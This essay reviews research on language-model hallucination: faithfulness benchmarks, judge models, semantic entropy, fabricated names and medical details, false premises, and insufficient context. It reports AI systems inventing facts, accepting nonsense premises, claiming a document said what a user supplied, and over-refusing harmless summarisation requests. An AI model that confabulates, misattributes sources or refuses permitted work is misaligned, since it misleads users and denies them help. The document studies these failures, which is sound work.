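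Models also tend to give their own outputs higher scores when they act as judges. Both FACTS papers average over several judges to reduce this bias, but that may not be enough. In the second version, the four highest grounding scores went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Two of these models are the judges, and the other two come from the same company as one of the judges. But GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0%, so any favouritism doesn't extend to every related model. Human scores for the same answers would show whether the judges favour their own and related models.

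FaithBench is a harder test because it includes only challenging examples. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors should do better on ordinary summaries. FaithBench also has a "questionable" label for examples on which people disagree, so some apparent detector errors are disagreements about what the source implies.

With FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues try to improve the judge model by showing it other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. This seems sensible for a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, but it is less useful for checking a summary of a new document, for which no marked examples exist.

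Models can rank differently on different measures of faithfulness. On FaithJudge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 16.05%, slightly higher than GPT-4o's. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study of scientific summaries, however, GPT-4o was among the models that overgeneralised most, and the Claude models were the exception to the tendency to overgeneralise.

### Plausible additions and true ones

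Additions are harder for a judge to detect than contradictions. If the source gives 4 of 30 patients and the answer has 14, the judge can compare the two numbers. To confirm that a detail was added, the judge has to establish that nothing in the document implies it, and the document may run to 32,000 tokens. Jacovi and colleagues note that specialised detectors either handle only short texts or can't do the reasoning this requires.

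Judge models are trained on much the same text as the models they score, so they tend to accept invented mechanisms that are plausible given that text. Melatonin and sleep often appear together, so a judge could easily accept "X raises evening melatonin" as a fair reading of a report that X improves sleep, whereas "X raises body height" would stand out. Detectors that compare sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) have a similar weakness because, as Li and Du observe, two related statements can have similar embeddings even when their facts conflict.

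This explanation is partly conjecture. The FACTS results don't group the missed answers by how plausible their additions were. A direct test would plant likely and unlikely additions in the same answers and count how many of each the judges missed. But the explanation fits the high miss rates, and judges also pass worked solutions with missing steps, which is another failure to notice that something is absent.

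Benchmarks differ in how they score additions that happen to be true. Jacovi and colleagues require the model to leave out external knowledge, even when it conflicts with the document, so the correct date "2016" in the mayoral summary would fail. They exempt claims that "do not require grounding", which presumably covers remarks such as "melatonin is a hormone", but the judge has to decide which claims qualify.

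FaithBench calls an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would find it acceptable. An addition from outside the passage is "unwanted" only if it is also not factual. These labels are closer to how people react to summaries, but they mix whether a claim is true with whether the source supports it, so they depend on what the annotator knows. An annotator who had heard that melatonin falls with age might label "one in three adults over 60" benign.

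### Copying, evasion and refusal

A model can get a perfect faithfulness score by copying sentences from the source. Vectara's length cap stops it from copying the whole passage, but it could still copy a fifth of the passage word for word and add nothing. That copy might leave out the main point, but this wouldn't lower the score because the formula counts only the claims in the answer.

A vague answer can also score well on support. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The source report fully supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell. FACTS Grounding therefore has its judge models first check whether an answer addresses the request, and it counts evasive answers as failures.

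Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. On the August 2025 copy of its leaderboard, Kimi-K2-Instruct had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but had summarised only 89.5% of the articles. In the worst case, if it had summarised the rest and added something unsupported every time, its rate would have been about 11.5%. The true figure is probably much lower, but a model that declines the hard articles still gets an easier test than other models. Vectara limited the main chart of its renewed leaderboard to models that answered at least 95% of the time.

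Whether a refusal deserves a penalty depends on the source. Jacovi and colleagues built FACTS Grounding from requests that the document could answer, so a model that declines has failed at something possible. With a thin source, declining may be the best answer, and a benchmark that counted it as a failure would reward invention. A high score on FACTS Grounding is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do when its source is one sentence on supplement X.

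### Semantic entropy

All of these methods need a source, but Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy was designed for questions asked without one. It measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question disagree. The idea is that the answers will vary more when the model is making them up than when it has learned the fact.

The method starts by putting the same question to a model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. An entailment model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. "X raises melatonin by a fifth" implies "X raises melatonin", but the reverse doesn't hold, so those stay apart. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is:

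H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Suppose we ask a model "How common is low evening melatonin in adults over 60?" ten times. It answers "one in three" four times, "one in four" three times and "half" three times. The entropy of these answers is about 1.57 bits, compared with 0 if all ten had the same meaning. The higher value is a sign that the figure may be invented.

Li and Du point out that the usual grouping procedure assigns each answer to exactly one group, and that the result can depend on the order in which it compares the answers. They instead let an answer belong partly to several groups. They also replace the formula above with Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable setting for how much rare answers count. They report more stable estimates, especially with few samples. Their method is for short answers, so a long answer would first need to be split into separate questions.

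Entropy can't detect an invention that the model repeats in every answer, whichever formula is used. Suppose the next question is how supplement X improves sleep. So much writing about sleep aids mentions melatonin that all ten answers might be "by raising evening melatonin". The entropy would then be 0, the same as for the capital of France, and Li and Du's version would also give 0. The method would therefore miss the invented mechanism, even though it would flag the invented prevalence figure.

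This isn't a failure under Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation, which covers only arbitrary claims, because a strong prior makes the model give the melatonin claim consistently. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a question with several correct answers can produce high entropy even when the model invents nothing. Checking against a source, where there is one, can catch the melatonin claim however many times the model repeats it.

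## What do models say about things that do not exist?

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) invented 200 names to test language models in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. One is *Solispira lumina*, which sounds like a bacterium. No such organism exists, so anything a model writes about its shape or habitat is unsupported, however reasonable it sounds. With a real bacterium, a judge would have to search the literature before calling such a detail unsupported.

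The user's question is usually the only source in such a test. A model that repeats the invented name is still faithful to the question, but it adds to the question when it describes the thing, explains it or bases advice on it.

### Convincing fake names

An invented name must look real but not match anything that exists. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes software that joins words or word fragments from existing concepts and discards any result that appears in a very large collection of web text. Without that filter, a random combination could be the name of a real drug, and a model's correct description of it would be counted as an invention. The software can also make new names whenever researchers need them, which helps because published test questions may end up in the training data of later models.

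Münch and colleagues invented four groups of 50 species names: pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), made-up Latin, a real genus with an invented species name (*Mycobacterium ferrum*), and an invented genus with a real species name (*Temporibacter coli*). They asked 57 models to rate how much is known about each species, and told them to answer "NA" if the name wasn't real or they had no information. In 33.6% of replies, the model rated knowledge of the nonexistent species as at least limited. This rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names.

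This test is gentle because it lets models abstain and asks only for a rating. Rating knowledge of a fake species as "limited" is a milder mistake than describing its cell wall. Some models still did badly. Llama 3 8B, for example, got 98% of the names wrong with the shortest prompt. A longer prompt that told it to answer "NA" for unreal species barely helped, with 97.5% wrong. The error rate fell to 74% only when the prompt also defined each level of knowledge.

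### Invented details in medical cases

Models can do much worse when the invented thing is a small detail in a request about something else. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The models answered with standard settings, with a cautionary prompt, and at a temperature of 0, producing 5,400 outputs in total. An output counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

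The models treated nonexistent things as real in 50 to 82% of cases. Adding a caution to the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%, so the 50 to 82% range must leave out at least some results with the caution. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as a single line reminding the model that the information in the case might be inaccurate. One of the senior researchers says it cut errors "nearly in half", but the average rate fell by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half.

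Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software take the most probable next token instead of picking with some randomness, did not significantly change the rate of invention. This suggests that the inventions weren't mainly caused by random sampling, and that explaining the fake test was often the most probable continuation for these models. Short versions of the cases produced slightly more elaboration than long versions with the same medical content.

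Without a warning, GPT-5 did no better than older models. In Omar, Agbareia and colleagues' *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), it adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, and a mitigation prompt with a warning cut this to 7.67%.

GPT-5 rejected nearly all the fake bacteria but accepted most of the fake medical details. The difference in task is a more likely explanation than the difference in subject. Münch and colleagues asked directly whether anything was known about a name. In the medical cases, the model was asked to help with a patient and had to detect the problem unprompted. GPT-5's large improvement after a warning fits this explanation, because a model with no way to recognize that the details might be fake would be unlikely to improve so much.

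*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measures this difference more directly by comparing how often models object to a false statement when the user asks them to verify it and when the user wants information. Models don't reliably object in the second case to statements they can recognize as false in the first, although the gap is smaller for some, such as Qwen 3.5. They also object less to a claim the user attributes to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. They may defer somewhat to a case written like a medical record too.

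A warning could also make a model express doubt about real tests that are rare. We would need to count those mistakes as well to know whether the warning improves the model's judgement or only makes it express more doubt.

### How much harm could the additions do?

An invented reference and an invented treatment both count as hallucinations, but only the invented treatment is advice on how to treat a patient. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tried to separate the two. They put 100 questions about orthodontics to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, all without search tools. In 20 questions the subject was fabricated, and 25 hid a fabricated detail in a realistic question, such as a non-existent bracket system named among real ones. The other 55 contained nothing fabricated.

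| What counts | Answers out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination, including citations that the software failed to check | 449 | 89.8% |
| Any hallucination, without those citations | 371 | 74.2% |
| Clinically consequential content | 65 | 13.0% |

"Clinically consequential" means the content could change a treatment decision if a clinician acted on it. No clinician acted on the content, and no patient was involved.

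References account for much of the difference between the top and bottom rows. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, and the databases had no record of 48.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 per answer, and 15.8% were missing from the databases. Llama's overall hallucination rate was 100% and Claude's was 73%, but their rates of consequential content were only 16% and 10%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, no two models differed significantly on consequential content. This doesn't show that the models are equally safe, because the study was too small to rule out a difference as large as the one between Llama and Claude.

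The 13% figure depends on how many trick questions the benchmark contains. Consequential content appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a fabricated element and 1.8% of answers to the rest. Part of this difference comes from the coding rules, because an answer could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained something fabricated. The figure also depends on what the researchers chose to invent. They classed invented protocols as clinical, invented appliances as a waste of time, and invented studies as an obstacle to checking, so the rate was 70% for fabricated items about skull measurement and biomechanics and 0% for those about cases and landmark studies. If invented appliances also count as clinical, the overall figure rises from 13.0% to 24.8%, and I would not put much weight on either number.

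The software found none of its 36 hedging patterns in 88% of the long answers to questions about invented protocols and similar concepts. That is a high rate of unqualified answers, though a pattern list is a crude measure, and one hedge doesn't make an answer about an invented protocol safe to rely on.

Allaf and Ozcan also had a category for numbers without a verified source, such as a force to apply to a tooth or the prevalence of a condition. Their software flagged an answer with at least two unsupported numeric claims and no verified citation, or at least three such claims when fewer than 30% of its citations could be verified. It flagged 53 answers. The two researchers then rated each one without knowing which model had written it:

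- 9 contained a wrong value.
- 36 were acceptable but had no source.
- 8 were impossible to decide.

Most of these numbers were unsourced but not wrong, so an automatic check that treats every unsourced number as false would greatly overcount errors. But the researchers used a lenient standard. They accepted any value within the range that current evidence would support, even if that range was disputed, so a model could pass by guessing a typical value. One way to fail was to give a single universal figure for something that varies with age or population, which is the same mistake as widening a claim's scope.

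Allaf and Ozcan call their benchmark a stress test and say that its rates don't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. They acknowledge that they devised the severity levels after the main analysis, that no outside clinician rated the answers, and that they asked each model each question only once. They also didn't test systems that retrieve documents. Retrieval should reduce fake citations, but they point out that it doesn't by itself give a model the judgement to reject a false premise.

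### Questions that make no sense

A question can be nonsensical even when every word in it is real. Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* collects 100 such questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One legal question concerns the "Fiduciary Intensity" of the paragraphs in a board resolution. The project page names some of the benchmark's 13 techniques. One is the "plausible nonexistent framework", a method that sounds established but isn't. Another is the "misapplied mechanism", a real process placed where it can't operate, so a model that accepts the premise has to invent an explanation of how it works there.

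Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each answer as "clear pushback" if it rejects the premise, "partial challenge" if it raises a problem but still engages with the premise, or "accepted nonsense" if it treats the question as valid. Arena's account of the benchmark reports clear pushback rates from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations. The table shows a selection of these, plus GPT-5.5 chat from the project page's May 2026 update.

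| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent beta | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

Newer models have come out since, though newer models don't always score higher on this test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48%, more than its successor. Anthropic's models went from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6, and Arena concludes that developers can train this ability. Results also depend on the choice of questions. GPT-5.5 chat accepted the nonsense in 27 of these 100 questions, but in 27 of the 55 questions in the benchmark's first version.

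The main objection to the benchmark, made in *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* after an analysis of 8,000 published answers, is that it confuses noticing nonsense with refusing to help. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave this answer the lowest grade because their instructions treat reinterpreting a nonsense term and then answering as a failure. I think the critique is right about this answer. The model told the user that the term wasn't standard and that the definition was its own proposal, which counts as a partial challenge under the benchmark's public description.

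But the critique found explicit signs of detection in only 194 of the 3,242 answers with the lowest grade, or 6%. Moving them all up to the middle grade would raise DeepSeek's average from 0.43 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 2 and leave Anthropic's near 1.36, so the ranking would not change.

The strict grading also has a good defence, which the critique itself acknowledges. A model that notices the problem but doesn't get it across hasn't helped the user much. The judges are instructed to consider whether the user would still believe the premise after reading the response. If a model mentions in its first sentence that a term is unusual and then spends a page calculating with it, many readers will remember the calculation. *Pushback in a Haystack* finds that when models do correct false assertions, they often obscure the correction by mixing it with affirmation.

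The same dispute affects the result on reasoning. Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Arena reports that this doesn't reliably improve detection and makes it worse for several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they get. The critique attributes the result to length, since reasoning made most non-Claude models write more and longer answers tended to score lower. Its best example is a legal question about "attributable elasticity". Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there was none and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", assembled an answer from several theories, and got zero. The critique describes the second answer as showing deeper understanding. The zero seems fair to me, because a lawyer who read that answer would probably conclude that the question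 made sense.

The judges are less reliable than the precise percentages suggest. They disagreed on about 30% of answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely used the middle grade. GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did. But the Claude judge was slightly harsher on Anthropic's models than the other two were, so favouritism doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

A more basic weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a useless model that objected to everything it was asked would get a perfect score.

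### An on-device model with a control group

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, avoided that problem by adding 150 answerable questions to 110 with a false premise. They tested the general language model that Apple lets developers build into their apps, which has about 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It runs on the user's device, typically with no server to check its answers. They counted a confabulation when the model gave a substantive answer and rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

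Apple's model made up answers to 69.1% of the false-premise questions. The rates for three models of similar size were 26.4% (Gemma 3 4B), 12.7% (Llama 3.2 3B) and 7.3% (Ministral 3B). Apple's model wrongly refused only 0.7% of the answerable questions.

Some of the gap may come from the confidence threshold. On factual questions, Apple's model rated its confidence at 98.8 on average, and its ratings were no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A model that invented as much but gave lower ratings would look better on this test. The comparison models also ran on a hosted service instead of on a device. Pandey and colleagues matched the questions and the grading, but they can't rule out that this difference affected the results.

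Llama 3.2 3B did fairly well on this test but claimed knowledge of 92% of the invented bacteria, so rates for nonexistent things depend on the test, as they do for summaries.

Apple's model was much more careful when it had a complete document to work from than when it had only a false premise. In 310 summarisation tasks, its summaries were the best supported of the four models' (86.2%, according to a judge model), although it refused 18.4% of these harmless requests and the others refused none.

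Users could hardly have spotted the errors from the writing. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 visible features of the answers, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it ranked the correct one higher about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Asking the model again was more informative. When the researchers took five answers to each question and had the system abstain if the answers disagreed, confident confabulation fell from 75.0% to 2.6% on 76 false-premise questions. The inventions evidently changed from one answer to the next, unlike a melatonin mechanism that a model repeats every time. However, with the same method, the system answered only 28.2% of ordinary factual questions.

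### From a stress test to ordinary use

To turn these rates into a forecast, we would need to know how often people's questions contain something that doesn't exist. None of these studies measures that. Allaf and Ozcan's figures do show how much it matters. If p is the share of questions with a fabricated element, the expected share of answers with clinically consequential content is:

0.267p + 0.018(1 − p)

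The overall rate of consequential errors is the published 13% when 45% of questions contain a fabricated element, as in the benchmark. It would be about 3% if one question in twenty did, and 2% if one in a hundred did. At those lower shares, most consequential errors would come from ordinary questions. The true rate for ordinary questions is probably higher than 1.8%, because the coding rules had no way to count a protocol that a model invented without prompting.

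Users' false premises also differ from those designed for tests. People misspell a drug, half-remember a diagnosis or copy a term from a bad web page. These mistakes are often close to something real, so a model may work out what the user meant. It may also answer about the real thing without mentioning the correction, which helps if it guessed right but is hard to notice if it guessed wrong. The premises in designed tests have no real counterpart to guess, so these tests don't measure how often a model would guess right.

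The tests apply most directly to users who don't know whether a thing is real and assume the model would tell them if it weren't. A fluent explanation looks like confirmation that the thing exists to a patient who has seen an unfamiliar medical test on a form, or a student who has read about a new theory in an essay. The medical cases suggest that such users should ask whether the thing exists before asking for an explanation.

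## What happens when the only source is weak or incomplete?

Searching for an unfamiliar name doesn't always settle whether the thing exists. If the search finds only one unreliable page, a model can report it accurately and still mislead the user. An incomplete source may be entirely true but lack the answer, so the model has to abstain or add something that isn't in the source.

### A disease with four sources

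In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how text on the internet ends up in chatbots' answers. The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

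The preprints contain obvious jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), describes software that detects the condition with 92% accuracy, but also says that "this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial with "fifty made-up individuals". Other signs take a little knowledge to spot. Both papers put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red, and the second lists skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

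In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that excessive blue light causes it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen time. She had expected so few mentions of the word to have no effect.

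The chatbots more likely found it through live web search than in their training data. The first preprint went online on 26 April and the second on 6 May, so the April answers must have come from the blog posts or from a preprint less than a week old, and developers rarely retrain a model that quickly. Osmanovic Thunström, however, mostly describes the experiment as a lesson about training data.

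Press reports also mention a prevalence of 1 in 90,000. This figure comes from the abstract of the first preprint, which gives it as "roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals". It looks like something a chatbot would invent, but the team made it up, and a chatbot that repeated it added nothing. By de Boer and colleagues' definition, this isn't confabulation, because the model is misinformed.

The origin of Gemini's statement about the cause is less clear. The first preprint reports only a "potential link" with blue light and calls the exact cause elusive. The second suggests that blue light causes the condition, but it wasn't online yet. Gemini may have turned the link into a cause, as models do when they summarise real papers, or one of the blog posts may have done so first.

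Whether the chatbots were faithful to the first preprint depends on how much of it they had. A careful reader of the whole paper would conclude that the condition doesn't exist, but the same reader would believe in it after seeing only the abstract, which contains no sign of a joke. Retrieval software often passes a model short excerpts, and an excerpt from the abstract would have left out every admission that the paper was a joke.

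Human readers also missed the jokes. A peer-reviewed article cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström thinks made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. The preprint server withdrew the second paper in April 2026, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content" (*Withdrawn*, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024).

The published accounts quote a handful of answers, which show that four weak sources can be enough for a chatbot to describe the disease as real. They don't show how often this happens, because they don't count the times a chatbot said it could find no such disease.

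### False claims in clinical language

Omar and colleagues, who planted fabricated tests and signs in patient cases, published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The false claims came from three kinds of text, which HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes:

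- conversations from public forums and social media
- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation inserted
- 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked

The researchers posed each prompt once in neutral form and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as a slippery-slope argument. Much of the 3.4 million therefore repeats the same material in different wording. For each run, they recorded whether the model accepted the false claim and whether it detected the fallacy.

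Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted false claims more readily in doctors' text than in social media posts. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions.

A model can reasonably give a hospital note more weight than a forum post, as a doctor would. This becomes dangerous when the model accepts a recommendation in the note despite having enough medical knowledge to reject it. A faithfulness test wouldn't catch this, because the note does contain the recommendation.

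The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clinical language, though *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) treats the study as evidence that medical wording helps false claims get past safety filters. The social media material consisted of health myths, and models' training data probably includes many rebuttals of those. Researchers wrote each false recommendation for one patient's discharge note, so it has no published rebuttal, and true statements surround it. To test the effect of the wording itself, researchers would need to put the same false claim in both kinds of text.

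### Questions about breaking news

Some questions have no good source yet because the event has only just happened. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on such questions in February 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles. In August 2026 the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

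Full Fact's list has 33 entries from before the fact checks appeared and 6 from after. The entries can't be used to calculate a rate of wrong answers, because Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, or to count wrong answers, because one entry can cover up to four models.

Most of the errors were misidentified images and videos, and some included a lot of detail. When asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT said it matched footage of a fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv that the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on 26 October 2024. The date, outlet and street make the answer sound as if someone had traced the video.

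OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. This may well explain why ChatGPT got the video wrong, but it makes the answer look worse, because if ChatGPT couldn't see the video, it had no basis for naming a street and should have declined to answer.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer channels rather than the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, which made the retest easier than the original questions.

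Sometimes a chatbot answered correctly but then added a claim the question didn't call for. One Gemini model correctly said there were no reports that Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. It also said that King Charles had expressed concerns about the mayor's policies, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

Better sources helped, but not every time. After fact checks were published, every model that had mistaken a fake image of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one corrected itself, but two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

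NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025, before and after chatbots gained web search. The share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero, and the share that drew false information rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Decoder. The remaining share, presumably answers that debunked the claim, must have grown from 51% to 65%. So false answers replaced slightly more than half of the refusals, and useful answers replaced the rest.

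Web search may be only part of the cause. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also updated their chatbots to decline fewer prompts, and NewsGuard's totals don't show how much each change contributed.

### Sufficient context

Full Fact's and NewsGuard's tests mix bad sources with missing ones. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked specifically at missing information. They classify pairs of a question and its accompanying text, called the context. The context is sufficient if and only if the question has some plausible answer given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one that could be an answer to the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a place.

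A page can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "page not found" error is named after. A passage that puts the room at CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains why web pages go missing doesn't answer the question.

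The context also has to rule out other possible answers. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille would settle it. By the same standard, the one-sentence report on supplement X isn't sufficient to answer a question about how X works.

Context can be false and still count as sufficient under this definition. For example, the abstract of the first bixonimania preprint is sufficient for the question "How common is bixonimania?", but the full paper arguably isn't, because it also calls the disease fictional and contradictory information counts as insufficient.

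To test the idea, people labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts without using the reference answers, and judged 63 contexts sufficient and 52 insufficient. The researchers made the insufficient ones hard to spot, often by including a name from the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, so the researchers used it to label three larger datasets.

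The table gives the results for the 115 human-labelled cases. All five models date from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
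| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All the models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most reliable model when the context was sufficient, went from 2 wrong answers in 63 to 19 in 52 when it was insufficient. Its performance with complete documents was therefore a poor predictor of its performance with incomplete ones. GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers barely changed, although with only 52 questions, a few answers can change the percentages a lot.

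On the larger datasets, the strongest models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing. Joren and colleagues think the correct answers came mostly from what the models learned in training. The researchers count such answers as correct, but a test of faithfulness would usually mark them as failures.

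Joren and colleagues also report that models "paradoxically" abstained less often when given retrieved documents than when given none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%.

These falls are less paradoxical than they sound, because the figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. It is sensible for a model that can't look anything up to abstain on these. FreshQA's documents were sufficient to answer 77.4% of the questions, so a model that relied only on the documents and made no mistakes would have abstained on 22.6%. That is close to Gemini's rate but less than half of Claude's.

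The number of wrong answers is better evidence of harm. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. Part of this rise may come from the questions themselves, because the first figure covers all of them and the second covers only those for which the documents fell short, and those questions may be harder. Comparing the same questions with and without the inadequate documents would show how much of the rise the documents cause. Still, a sixfold rise is large, and it fits the idea that a page on the right topic makes a model more likely to answer.

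### Premises that a model can use

A gap in the source is easier to overlook if something else fills it. Madiraju (2026) tested this in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, using newer models than Joren and colleagues did, though only small ones. He took school maths problems and added to each question one premise that the problem didn't support. Some premises supplied a number the model could calculate with, and others supplied a useless fact.

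In one problem, a man called Jones has 14 items, with no price given. When the premise "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" was added, a model replied that it couldn't work out the total in dollars because the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price wasn't in the problem.

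Madiraju tested four models on 150 items in each condition and varied whether the premise concerned someone in the problem or someone outside it. He recorded how often a model flagged the question as unanswerable and how often it gave an answer. The table covers premises about someone in the problem.

| Model | Flagged, useless premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
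|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

In both versions, usable premises lowered flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised answering by 9 to 37 points. The drop in flagging was smaller for the larger model in each family, but all four models still showed it.

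The percentages for flagging and answering can add up to more than 100 because a response can do both. When given a usable premise, Gemma-4-26B must have done both in at least 27% of its responses. Some of those may have been good answers, such as "The problem gives no price, but at $3 each the total is $42."

Madiraju acknowledges that the model may be reasoning conditionally. People in ordinary conversation accept each other's premises, and the prompts didn't instruct the models to reject them. That seems the best reading of the Jones example, since what a user says is part of the source and $42 follows from it. The useless premise, by contrast, leaves the question with no answer, so a sensible person would also object to it more often.

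Another result is harder to excuse. When given passages from an encyclopedia-style reading test, models sometimes introduced a calculation with words such as "The passage states" and then gave the premise that Madiraju had added. This attributes the user's number to the document, though a model can answer conditionally without doing so. Madiraju doesn't report how often this happened.

In the other experiment, he put a wrong number in the middle of a worked solution and had Gemma-4-E2B finish it. The model could have checked the number against the problem. It reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time when he deleted a number late in the solution, but only 34.5% of the time when he replaced that number with a wrong one. It flagged the wrong numbers in about a third of cases. The model could evidently work out the right value, but it usually didn't do so when a value was already there.

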